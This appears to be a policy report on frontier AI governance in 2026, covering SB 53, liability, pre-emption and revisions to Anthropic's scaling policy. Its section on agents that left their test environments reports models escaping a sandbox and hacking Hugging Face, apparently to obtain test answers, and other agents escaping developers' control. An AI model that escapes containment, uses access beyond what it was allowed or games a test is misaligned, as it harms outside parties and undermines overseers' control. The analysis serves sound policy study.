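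Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their frontier AI frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has drafted templates. Feakins and colleagues, who specialise in safety engineering and law, warn of "paper safety", in which developers use a safety case merely to rubber-stamp a decision. They think this is a particular risk when developers write the case after training, because by then they can argue only that their tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine's safety depends on design decisions made throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the argument before training and keep revising it until they retire the model.

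This would avoid one of the faults in the Nimrod case, because people would write the argument while they could still change the design. But it would be difficult for AI, because developers cannot yet reliably explain how a training decision produces a particular behaviour. For now, much of the evidence will have to come from tests. That makes the reviewer's work more important, and a legal duty to hire an independent reviewer achieves little if the reviewer doesn't read the material, as QinetiQ failed to do.

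### Banks whose plans regulators rejected

Under American law, regulators can reject a large bank's bankruptcy plan as inadequate, a power that no state has over AI frameworks. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the largest banks have had to write resolution plans, often called living wills, that explain how they could go through bankruptcy without a public rescue or severe damage to the economy. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review each plan. If both find that it is "not credible", they list its deficiencies and the bank must submit a revised version. A bank that still falls short can face higher capital requirements or limits on its growth, and eventually an order to sell parts of its business.

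The power took some years to have an effect. In 2014, two years after the first plans arrived, the agencies criticised 11 large banks' plans for relying on unrealistic assumptions about how customers and trading partners would behave in a crisis. The FDIC formally found the plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join the finding, so the banks faced no sanctions.

In April 2016 the agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The agencies disagreed about the plans of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and neither rejected Citigroup's. The five banks had until October to fix the problems, and four had done so by December. The agencies barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies, and lifted the restrictions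 in April 2017 after it improved its plan.

Besides revising their documents, the banks simplified their networks of subsidiaries, set aside cash where a failing unit would need it, and changed financial contracts so that trading partners could not all pull out at once. Other rules introduced after the crisis also pushed banks to make such changes. But the regulators named particular faults and the banks fixed them within months, which is more direct evidence of the requirement's effect than an industry-wide improvement would be.

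Nobody knows whether the plans would work, because none of the eight banks has failed since. When Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but arranged a takeover by UBS instead. A regulator that rejects weak plans can make companies prepare more seriously, but the preparation may not help in a real crisis.

There are few enough frontier developers for officials to review each framework as closely as the agencies reviewed those eight banks' plans, and ARI's proposed adequacy check would give officials a similar power. But they would start with much less knowledge than the bank examiners, who had long experience of the businesses they were judging and could see their accounts. The 2014 episode also suggests that two agencies should not share the power to reject, because one can block the other.

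### Complaints under SB 53

California had not announced any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect. The public record consists mainly of complaints by the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' policies.

One complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cyber-attacks under its Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached the threshold. At that level, the framework called for safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had broken commitments that California law now made binding (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated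 California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not. OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the model's system card. It had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the original text was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release, and pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing long tasks unaided.

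If the wording really was ambiguous, the Attorney General would have trouble proving a breach, and readers couldn't have known from the framework when the safeguards applied. OpenAI both wrote the rule and decided that its model fell outside it. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. A similar complaint would be harder to make under OpenAI's later legal framework, which doesn't tie safeguards to its cyber tiers.

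In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint is a better test of enforcement because it is easier to establish whether a company has published a document than whether a model has long-range autonomy. It has not led to any public action either.

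### Agents that left their test environments

The most serious known incident of the year happened in July, during an OpenAI safety test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. The models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its models. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had left test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

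OpenAI had a published framework at the time, and California required the framework to address risks from the company's own use of its models. But the promises in AI frameworks mostly concern what a company does once tests show that a model is dangerous, and in this case the danger came from the test itself. A minimum standard for release would not have prevented the incident, but a rule on the security of test environments might have.

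SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law's narrow reporting duty leaves out safety evaluations of this kind. OpenAI published its own account, but another company could lawfully have kept quiet. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to cover the monitoring of models during training and evaluation. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) reports that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before.

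State officials responded mainly under older laws. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states told OpenAI in a letter that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They asked it to preserve its records and stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could do so responsibly. California opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

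California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyber-attacks and that no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

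In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. Its new measures include more isolated test environments and tighter controls on agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

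The state's choice of laws may reflect the remedies it wants. SB 53 provides for a fine, while the suit asks a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. The suit also seeks fines, but these are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. It may also be easier to prove that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading than that it broke a framework it had written in general terms. SB 53 was intended to make developers more transparent, but it had not given officials the facts they needed about the incidents. The state had to issue subpoenas, and it complains that OpenAI answered with published material and a few dozen redacted messages.

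### What eleven months of evidence can support

The clearest case in 2026 of a governance document affecting a developer's conduct is OpenAI's pause in training over Astra. OpenAI was following its voluntary framework, not the one it wrote to comply with the law. The break-in at Hugging Face had happened only weeks earlier, so OpenAI might have paused without any written rule.

KQED, however, cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as their models neared dangerous thresholds. Competition could explain this as easily as the new laws could.

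Nobody can yet say whether SB 53 has made any developer safer. Bennear could compare thousands of plants in states with and without a planning law, over several years. California's law applies to perhaps a dozen companies, including all the leading American ones, so there is no similar group outside it to compare them with. Most of the covered companies had voluntary frameworks before the law took effect. Their models also became much better at hacking during the year, which could have caused more incidents even if the companies had become more careful. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed any escapes. There is no reliable count of earlier ones, and a rise in disclosures could mean more accidents or more openness.

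From January 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. This will be the first official count. The law defines these incidents so narrowly that the summary may not include the break-in at Hugging Face.

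## Whether people exposed to the risks are better protected

In July, models in an OpenAI hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. Hugging Face and the customers who kept their work there became affected parties. So would the patients of a hospital whose computers an AI agent shuts down, or the residents of a city where someone releases a pathogen made with a model's help. Users accept a developer's terms and can stop using a product they distrust, but affected parties have no such choice, and most will never read a safety framework.

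A governance document could give people exposed to the risks information, make the developer owe them a duty, or let them enforce that duty, but one doesn't guarantee the others. Passengers delayed by a car parked in a bus lane can't sue the driver, who owes the duty to the city, whereas a pedestrian hit by a car can claim compensation because the driver broke a duty to them. American laws on frontier AI mostly work like the bus lane rule. The developer must publish information and keep its promises, and it answers to the state if it doesn't.

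### Whose harm counts

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
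- carry out a cyber-attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage, and neither does harm from the lawful activities of the federal government. CSIS notes that earlier American bills set the threshold at 100 deaths. But legislators also narrowed the Californian bill late in its passage, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that some kinds of incident now had to cause actual harm to be reportable.

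The EU has no such minimum. Its definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches. The comparison is slightly unfair to the American states, because the EU list covers what developers must report after something goes wrong. The risks developers must prevent are "systemic" ones, which have to be large in scale, though the AI Act doesn't set a number of deaths.

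Suppose a criminal buys access to a model from Alder, the imaginary developer, and tells it to extort money from a group of hospitals. The model works alone for two days and locks the patient records and the machines that dispense drugs. Twelve patients die, 30 are seriously injured, and the damage comes to $200 million.

The attack harmed 42 people, so it falls below both American thresholds. Alder's framework doesn't have to cover attacks of this size, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk wouldn't apply to what Alder had said about them. Alder probably wouldn't have to report the deaths to the state either. Prosecutors could argue that the attack might easily have harmed 60 people, so the risk was catastrophic even though the outcome wasn't. They would have to win that argument before they could do anything under the act.

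On a literal reading, if the criminal had directed the model at every step, the attack would not fit the definition even if it killed 500 people, because the model would have had human oversight and would not have escaped anyone's control.

| Event | The three states | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on the hospitals | Probably no report | Report within 10 days for the deaths, or 2 if the disruption to critical infrastructure is serious enough |
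| A model escapes its developer's control and injures one person | Report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Report within 15 days if the injury is serious |
| A chatbot encourages one user's suicide | No report | Probably a report within 10 days |
| A model manipulates voters on a large scale | No report | Possibly a report within 15 days, as a violation of fundamental rights |

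People are already suing over deaths like the suicide in the table. OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, mental health crises or violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). In one, described in Tech Justice Law's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI*, Kristie Carrier is suing for product liability, negligence, wrongful death and unfair competition, and wants the court to order safeguards that are on by default. The courts have yet to establish the allegations. Under the frontier AI laws, such deaths would not count as a catastrophe however many there were, because each is a separate incident and encouraging self-harm is not among the model behaviours the definition covers. The families therefore have to rely on ordinary injury law.

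Legislators chose a narrow definition so that a small state office could concentrate on disasters that no other law was written for, since chatbot makers already face other statutes and lawsuits. This works as long as people whose harms fall outside the definition can still use ordinary law.

### Who may enforce the laws

In California, New York and Illinois, only the Attorney General can seek penalties when a developer breaks its framework or fails to file a required report. New York's act rules out a private right to sue, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026). So does the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, and Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that the enacted law creates no such right. The law firm Steptoe reads California's act as giving a right to sue only to whistleblowers,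 who are employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can ask a court to stop retaliation and make the company pay their legal fees. Such a lawsuit protects the employee's job, but the danger the employee reported may continue.

Members of the public can report an incident in each state. Officials must review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public. Developers' reports are exempt from public-records requests, and officials publish anonymised totals. A patient injured in the hospital attack therefore could not find out whether Alder had reported it, or whether it had reported a similar attack the month before.

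Legislators had practical reasons for this too. Thousands of people could otherwise sue over the same late report, and companies might respond by writing as little as possible. Secrecy about incidents also stops attackers from learning which methods worked. But affected parties depend on the priorities and budget of one elected official in each state.

Victims keep the claims they already had under existing law, because all three statutes leave those rights and remedies intact. This may matter more to victims than anything else in the statutes. California courts presume negligence when someone breaks a statute, the breach causes an injury of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim belongs to the group it was meant to protect. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework. If Alder had promised to cut off accounts that attack hospitals and then failed to do so, an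 injured patient could try to use the broken promise in a negligence case. The small scale of the attack might keep the presumption from applying, since SB 53 aims at larger disasters, but the promise would still be useful evidence.

The same reasoning gives Alder another incentive to promise little. A patient could still argue that any careful company would have cut off the account, but would need expert witnesses to prove it. New York's act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else, in this case the criminal, was responsible.

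In the EU, only the European Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models. A company that builds products on a model has a specific right to complain to the Commission's AI Office about the model's developer. A person injured by the model has only the general right to complain to a national authority, which can't fine the developer under those rules. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, offers victims more. It treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker must pay for injuries caused by a defect, even if the maker wasn't at fault. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A minimum standard in a safety law could therefore make it much easier for victims to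 prove a case.

### Fixed clauses that outsiders can sue on

Prescribed text can also create a right directly. The EU restricts the export of personal data to countries whose laws don't protect it adequately. A European company can still send customer records to a processor in India, for example, if both companies sign standard contractual clauses written by the European Commission. The current set dates from 2021. The companies pick the version that fits their relationship and fill in annexes on the data and the security measures. They can add their own terms, but they can't change the Commission's clauses or contradict them.

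The clauses protect the customers whose records are transferred. In many legal systems, someone who hasn't signed a contract can't sue on it, so the Commission included a clause that lets these customers enforce most of the important promises against either company. The contract must be governed by the law of an EU country that recognises such rights. Customers can get a free copy of the clauses, sue in the courts of the country where they live, and claim compensation.

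Two companies negotiating alone would have little reason to include such a term, and the customer isn't there to ask for it. Prohibiting changes therefore makes contracts uniform and also stops the companies from negotiating away a promise to the customer.

In a 2019 survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the accounting firm EY, 88 per cent of respondents whose organisations moved data out of the EU relied on the clauses. There seems to be no count of how often individuals sue, but published judgments are rare. People seldom know where their data has gone, and their losses are usually too small to justify a lawsuit. The biggest penalty came from Ireland's data protection authority, which fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 over transfers under the clauses, ten years after the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems first complained about the company's transfers to the United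 States.

A legislature could adapt the method for AI developers. Suppose every contract between Alder and a business customer had to include this clause:

> Any person injured because either party failed to maintain the safeguards listed in Annex 1 may enforce this agreement against that party.

If a delivery company ran Alder's agents without the required monitoring and an agent shut down a hospital, the patients would have a claim without having to prove that either company owed them a duty. The clause would not cover a model that escapes during Alder's own tests, because there is no customer contract. The protection would also depend on what the annex requires, and if Alder wrote the annex, the patients would be able to enforce very little.

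The right to sue also helps people least when the harm is greatest. Someone with a $200,000 hospital bill can collect from a large company, but no company could compensate a million people for a pandemic. People exposed to harm on that scale need safeguards that work before it happens, and the right to sue helps them mainly if fear of a lawsuit makes a company more careful.

### Labels that companies couldn't change

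American drug law shows how prescribed text can leave injured people worse off. The outcomes of two Supreme Court cases, two years apart, depended on whether a manufacturer could change its own label.

Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of an arm after a clinic injected Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, by a method that let it reach an artery. She argued that the label should have warned more strongly against that method, and a jury awarded her about $7 million. The manufacturer, Wyeth, replied that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the award. The approved label was a minimum, and FDA rules allowed a brand-name manufacturer to strengthen a warning at once and seek approval afterwards, so Wyeth could have obeyed both federal law and Vermont's injury law.

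Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took metoclopramide, a stomach medicine, for several years and developed a severe movement disorder. Their pharmacists had given them generic versions. They too argued that the warnings were inadequate, given the growing evidence about long-term use. But federal rules require a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name original. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court ruled five to four that the manufacturers couldn't strengthen their warnings on their own, so they couldn't comply with both state and federal law. Federal law prevails in such a conflict, so the women lost.

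Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the majority opinion, accepted that the difference would make little sense to the two women, who could have sued if their pharmacists had given them the brand-name pills. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Court also rejected the argument that a generic manufacturer could comply with both laws by not selling the drug. The FDA proposed in 2013 to let generic manufacturers update their own labels, but withdrew the proposal in 2018.

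The same-label rule is sensible because doctors and patients need to know that the two versions are equivalent. It protects manufacturers from lawsuits only by accident, and a legislature that prescribes AI documents could make the same mistake. If a federal rule gave every developer the same list of safeguards and allowed no substitutes, a patient who argued that Alder should have used a better safeguard would face PLIVA's defence. After Bartlett, it might not help the patient to answer that Alder could have kept the model off the market.

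The remedy is to let developers do more than the document requires without asking permission. If federal law required safeguards once a model breached 30 test networks but allowed a company to act at 20, Alder could not claim that the law prevented it from acting sooner, and a jury could still decide that waiting until 30 was careless. A common form should likewise leave developers open to liability if it has room for extra warnings.

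### Safe harbours and pre-emption

A legislature can also remove claims on purpose. A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it follows a prescribed standard, while pre-emption displaces state law, sometimes including injury claims. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill with an unusually broad safe harbour, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. It would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage, if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol before release. The protection would not have applied if the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

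The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of seven topics, including the actions the developer "may" take when a model reaches a threshold. A developer that already had a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to the EU's code of practice or by letting a federal agency test its models.

Under this bill, Alder could have published its threshold of 60 breached networks, released a model that breached 45, and been immune if the model went on to kill 100 people. If the model had killed 99 people and caused less than $1 billion in damage, Alder would not have been immune, and the families could have sued in the normal way.

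OpenAI defended the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it, and its head of state government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that people who engage in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, so a test of intent or recklessness holds developers to a very low standard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get near-total protection from liability in return for meeting a weak requirement. SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July, does not include this protection.

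There is a better case for a narrower safe harbour. A company that invests in meeting a demanding public standard can reasonably want assurance that it won't lose everything if a jury later prefers a different safeguard, and the promise of protection may attract companies to the standard. The bank privacy form spread this way, but it protected banks only from claims that their notices were incomplete and didn't affect customers' claims for stolen money. For AI, the equivalent would protect a developer that used the official template from penalties over the template's headings.

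Under Anthropic's June 2026 framework, complying with federal rules would give developers no immunity or safe harbour under state law, nor even a presumption in their favour. Congress would displace state rules only if it enacted measures at least as strong as the framework's, and only for specific functions such as testing models for catastrophic risk. People could still bring injury claims, and courts would resolve unclear wording in favour of the states.

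That last rule guards against a danger illustrated by *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which a patient sued after a heart catheter burst during an operation. Congress had barred states from adding their own "requirements" for medical devices, and the Supreme Court decided that the word included the duties that juries enforce in injury cases. A federal AI law with similar wording might stop the hospital patients from suing, even if its sponsors had spoken only of sparing companies from 50 sets of paperwork. The wording on state disclosure laws in Anthropic's leaked bill raised this problem, because a company sued for failing to warn the public could have argued that a duty to warn is a duty to disclose. Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

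The White House wants more pre-emption. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the administration's recommendations to Congress in March 2026 would displace existing and future state laws on AI, according to CSIS. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the plan a framework to protect large technology companies at ordinary Americans' expense in *Trump Releases ‘Disgraceful’ AI Framework to Serve Big Tech*. States also pre-empt local governments. SB 53 overrides any local rule on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk adopted since the start of 2025, so San Francisco, where several of the companies are based, could not give its residents stronger protection than the state does.

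### Developers' own words in court

Outsiders who can't enforce the AI laws have sued developers over their public statements, mostly reassuring ones. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had misrepresented the safety of ChatGPT. The privacy group EPIC reports that the state also wants a ruling that OpenAI broke a duty of care to Florida's consumers. In October, eight more states brought similar suits. They seek penalties, damages and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. OpenAI told reporters that safety rules should apply to the whole industry, not to one company.

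On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued AI developers, basing their case on the companies' own warnings. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the suit quotes company leaders, including Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, on the danger that AI could destroy civilisation. The nonprofits also cite OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face break-in as a "warning shot". *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they cite a securities filing from two days earlier, in which Anthropic said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Companies usually put such warnings in filings to protect themselves from investors, but here people who own no shares have used one against the company.

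The suit asks a San Francisco court to stop the five companies from developing or releasing any system more capable than their best current one. It is based on California's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge business practices that are unfair or that break other laws. California's Supreme Court has allowed such claims even where the other law gave the plaintiffs no right to sue, unless legislators had clearly ruled them out. SB 53 lets only the Attorney General seek its civil penalty, but unlike the New York and Illinois laws, it doesn't explicitly bar private lawsuits. The nonprofits rely partly on the state's policy of promoting safe frontier AI, which presumably refers to SB 53. If a judge accepts that argument, Californians will have an indirect way to enforce frameworks that the legislature seemed to leave to the Attorney General.

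The plaintiffs face several obstacles. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, although the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by spending resources to counter the practice it objects to. The court can order a company to change its conduct or return money, but it can't award damages to victims. A judge may also think that legislators should decide whether to freeze a whole industry. Claims that a named company broke a specific promise in its framework, or lied about doing so, look more modest and easier to win.

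If companies can lose lawsuits over both reassuring and alarming statements, their lawyers will advise them to make fewer of both. Requiring developers to cover certain topics limits this effect, because they can't stay silent about their thresholds. But they can still be vague, and the hospital patients could do much more in court with a dated promise to monitor every account for attacks on hospitals than with Alder's line that it "takes the risk of cyber-attacks seriously".

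### A say in the drafting

None of the laws requires a developer to consult affected parties before it writes or changes its framework. Their influence comes earlier, when the laws are drafted, through groups that claim to speak for them. The California Legislature lists three organisations as the sources of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. According to CSIS, much the same companies and civil society groups have shaped the American bills and the EU's code, and the same philanthropic funders support some of those groups. CSIS adds that voices from the Global South are absent. Yet a pathogen released in California could kill people in Kenya, who had no representative in the state's legislature.

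SB 53 gives the public seats on one body, a 14-member consortium that will plan a public computing cluster. Three members must represent labour organisations and three must come from consumer advocates and similar groups, though legislative leaders appoint all six. The state's Department of Technology must consider stakeholders' views when it gives its yearly advice on who should count as a frontier developer, but the act's examples of stakeholders are academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

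Chemical plants provide a precedent for more direct consultation. Under the EU's Seveso III Directive, people who could be affected by a major accident must have an early opportunity to comment on the emergency plan for the area around a plant, and again if the authorities change it substantially. Their comments aren't binding, but they can alert officials to omissions, such as a nearby school. An AI developer has no equivalent local population to consult, and most people have no opinion on how many breached networks would be unacceptable. But hospitals, water companies and public health agencies know how an attack would affect them, and could say how much warning they would need.

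Consultation would be most useful when a company wants to weaken its framework. A legislature could require advance notice of any change that raises a danger threshold or removes a safeguard, with 30 days for comments before the change takes effect and an exception for urgent security fixes. California lets companies give their reasons afterwards. Under the stricter rule, Alder could still go from 30 networks back to 60, but the hospitals would know beforehand and could ask the Attorney General, their insurers or a reporter to investigate.

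## How prescribed and self-written documents keep up with change

Prescribed text can go out of date, as it has in American nuclear licensing. Developers can replace an outdated test much faster than legislators can, which is a large part of the case for letting companies write their own frameworks. But they can weaken a good promise just as quickly, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened promises they wrote themselves.

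### Safety reports for one kind of reactor

Anyone who wants to run a nuclear power plant in the United States must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a safety analysis report. In 1972 the NRC's predecessor published a standard format for these reports. Nearly all commercial applicants then wanted light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and keep the chain reaction going. The NRC's 1978 revision, subtitled "LWR Edition", had 17 chapters for that type of plant, including detailed sections on emergency core cooling and the steam system. Applicants could see from the format what to submit, and NRC staff had a review plan that followed the same chapters, so they knew where to find each item.

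The format fits newer reactor designs poorly. Some developers want to cool the core with liquid sodium, helium or molten salt, and some would dissolve the fuel in the salt. A section on how solid fuel rods behave when they overheat doesn't apply to a reactor whose fuel is liquid. The format also gives little space to dangers that water-cooled plants don't have, such as sodium catching fire in air. Applicants could use another format, but the NRC warned that its review might then take longer. Applicants with these designs also had to ask for exemptions from binding rules written for water-cooled reactors and agree on substitutes with NRC staff.

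In 2020, Oklo, a California company, used its own structure for an application to build a very small reactor without water cooling. The NRC rejected the application in January 2022 because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents or about which equipment mattered for safety. A better template might not have fixed the missing information. But nobody had a tested list of what an application for such a reactor should contain, and one might have exposed the gaps sooner.

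In 2019 Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) until the end of 2027 to write rules that would work for any reactor technology. The NRC published its proposal, known as Part 53, in October 2024. It requires every reactor to limit the release of radioactive material, which means controlling the chain reaction, the heat and any chemical reactions. It also limits the radiation dose that a person at the edge of the site could receive in an accident. Applicants choose how to meet these requirements and must show that their design does, partly by analysing which accidents are likely and how bad they would be. The disadvantage is that reviewers must assess an unfamiliar argument for each design, and applicants know less about what will satisfy them.

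About half a century passed between the first format and the proposal. The delay did little harm while everyone built the same kind of plant, and existing operators had no reason to press for a change. AI developers change their products much faster, and a template that assumed chatbots in 2023 would have had no place for agents that run for days. However, the NRC's experience is a weaker argument against fixed headings for who approves a release or who can overrule the safety team, because those questions don't depend on the technology.

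### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The early versions defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the one before. ASL-3 safeguards protect mainly against individuals and small groups who want to misuse or steal a model. ASL-4 safeguards would have to withstand much stronger attackers.

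In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It had dropped that promise by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and that Anthropic later said it had set the ability thresholds for ASL-4. It had not published the detailed warning tests it had also promised. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic wrote that it dropped the promise because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups and keeping it would add "unnecessary complexity".

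Days before the same release, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable, but a company that changes a standard just before having to meet it will find it hard to convince outsiders that this reasoning prompted the change.

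In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still promised that if a new model matched or exceeded one that needed ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". A footnote weakened this promise by saying that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. GovAI found that the 2023 version had a much narrower exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

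In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The table compares the last version before the rewrite with the one in force since July.

| Subject | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training until ASL-3 security is in place | Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all competitors near that level have strong safeguards; otherwise "strongly consider" a pause |
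| Theft of models by states | ASL-4 security expected at the higher thresholds | Roughly equivalent security recommended to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Public goals and risk reports once AI doubles the pace of progress or could replace the company's researchers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Included with biological and chemical weapons | No threshold |
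| Cyber-attacks | Under continuing assessment, with no threshold | Not in the list of thresholds |
| A rival's better safeguard | No commitment | A "significant effort" to match it if the cost is similar |

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Second, the federal government had done little about AI safety, although Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade it to act. Third, some of the strictest safeguards were more than any one company could achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security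 against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who put it more bluntly in TIME, saying it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

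If a regulator had written Anthropic's 2023 thresholds into law, it would have faced the same inconclusive trials. Competition, however, would be much less of a reason under a law that held every developer to the same safeguards. GovAI therefore argues that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, which the company began to do in June.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Others cite the footnote and reply that the promise to pause was always conditional. Even so, as GovAI observes, Anthropic let people believe the promise was firm. That is a serious fault in a document meant to tell outsiders what a company will do.

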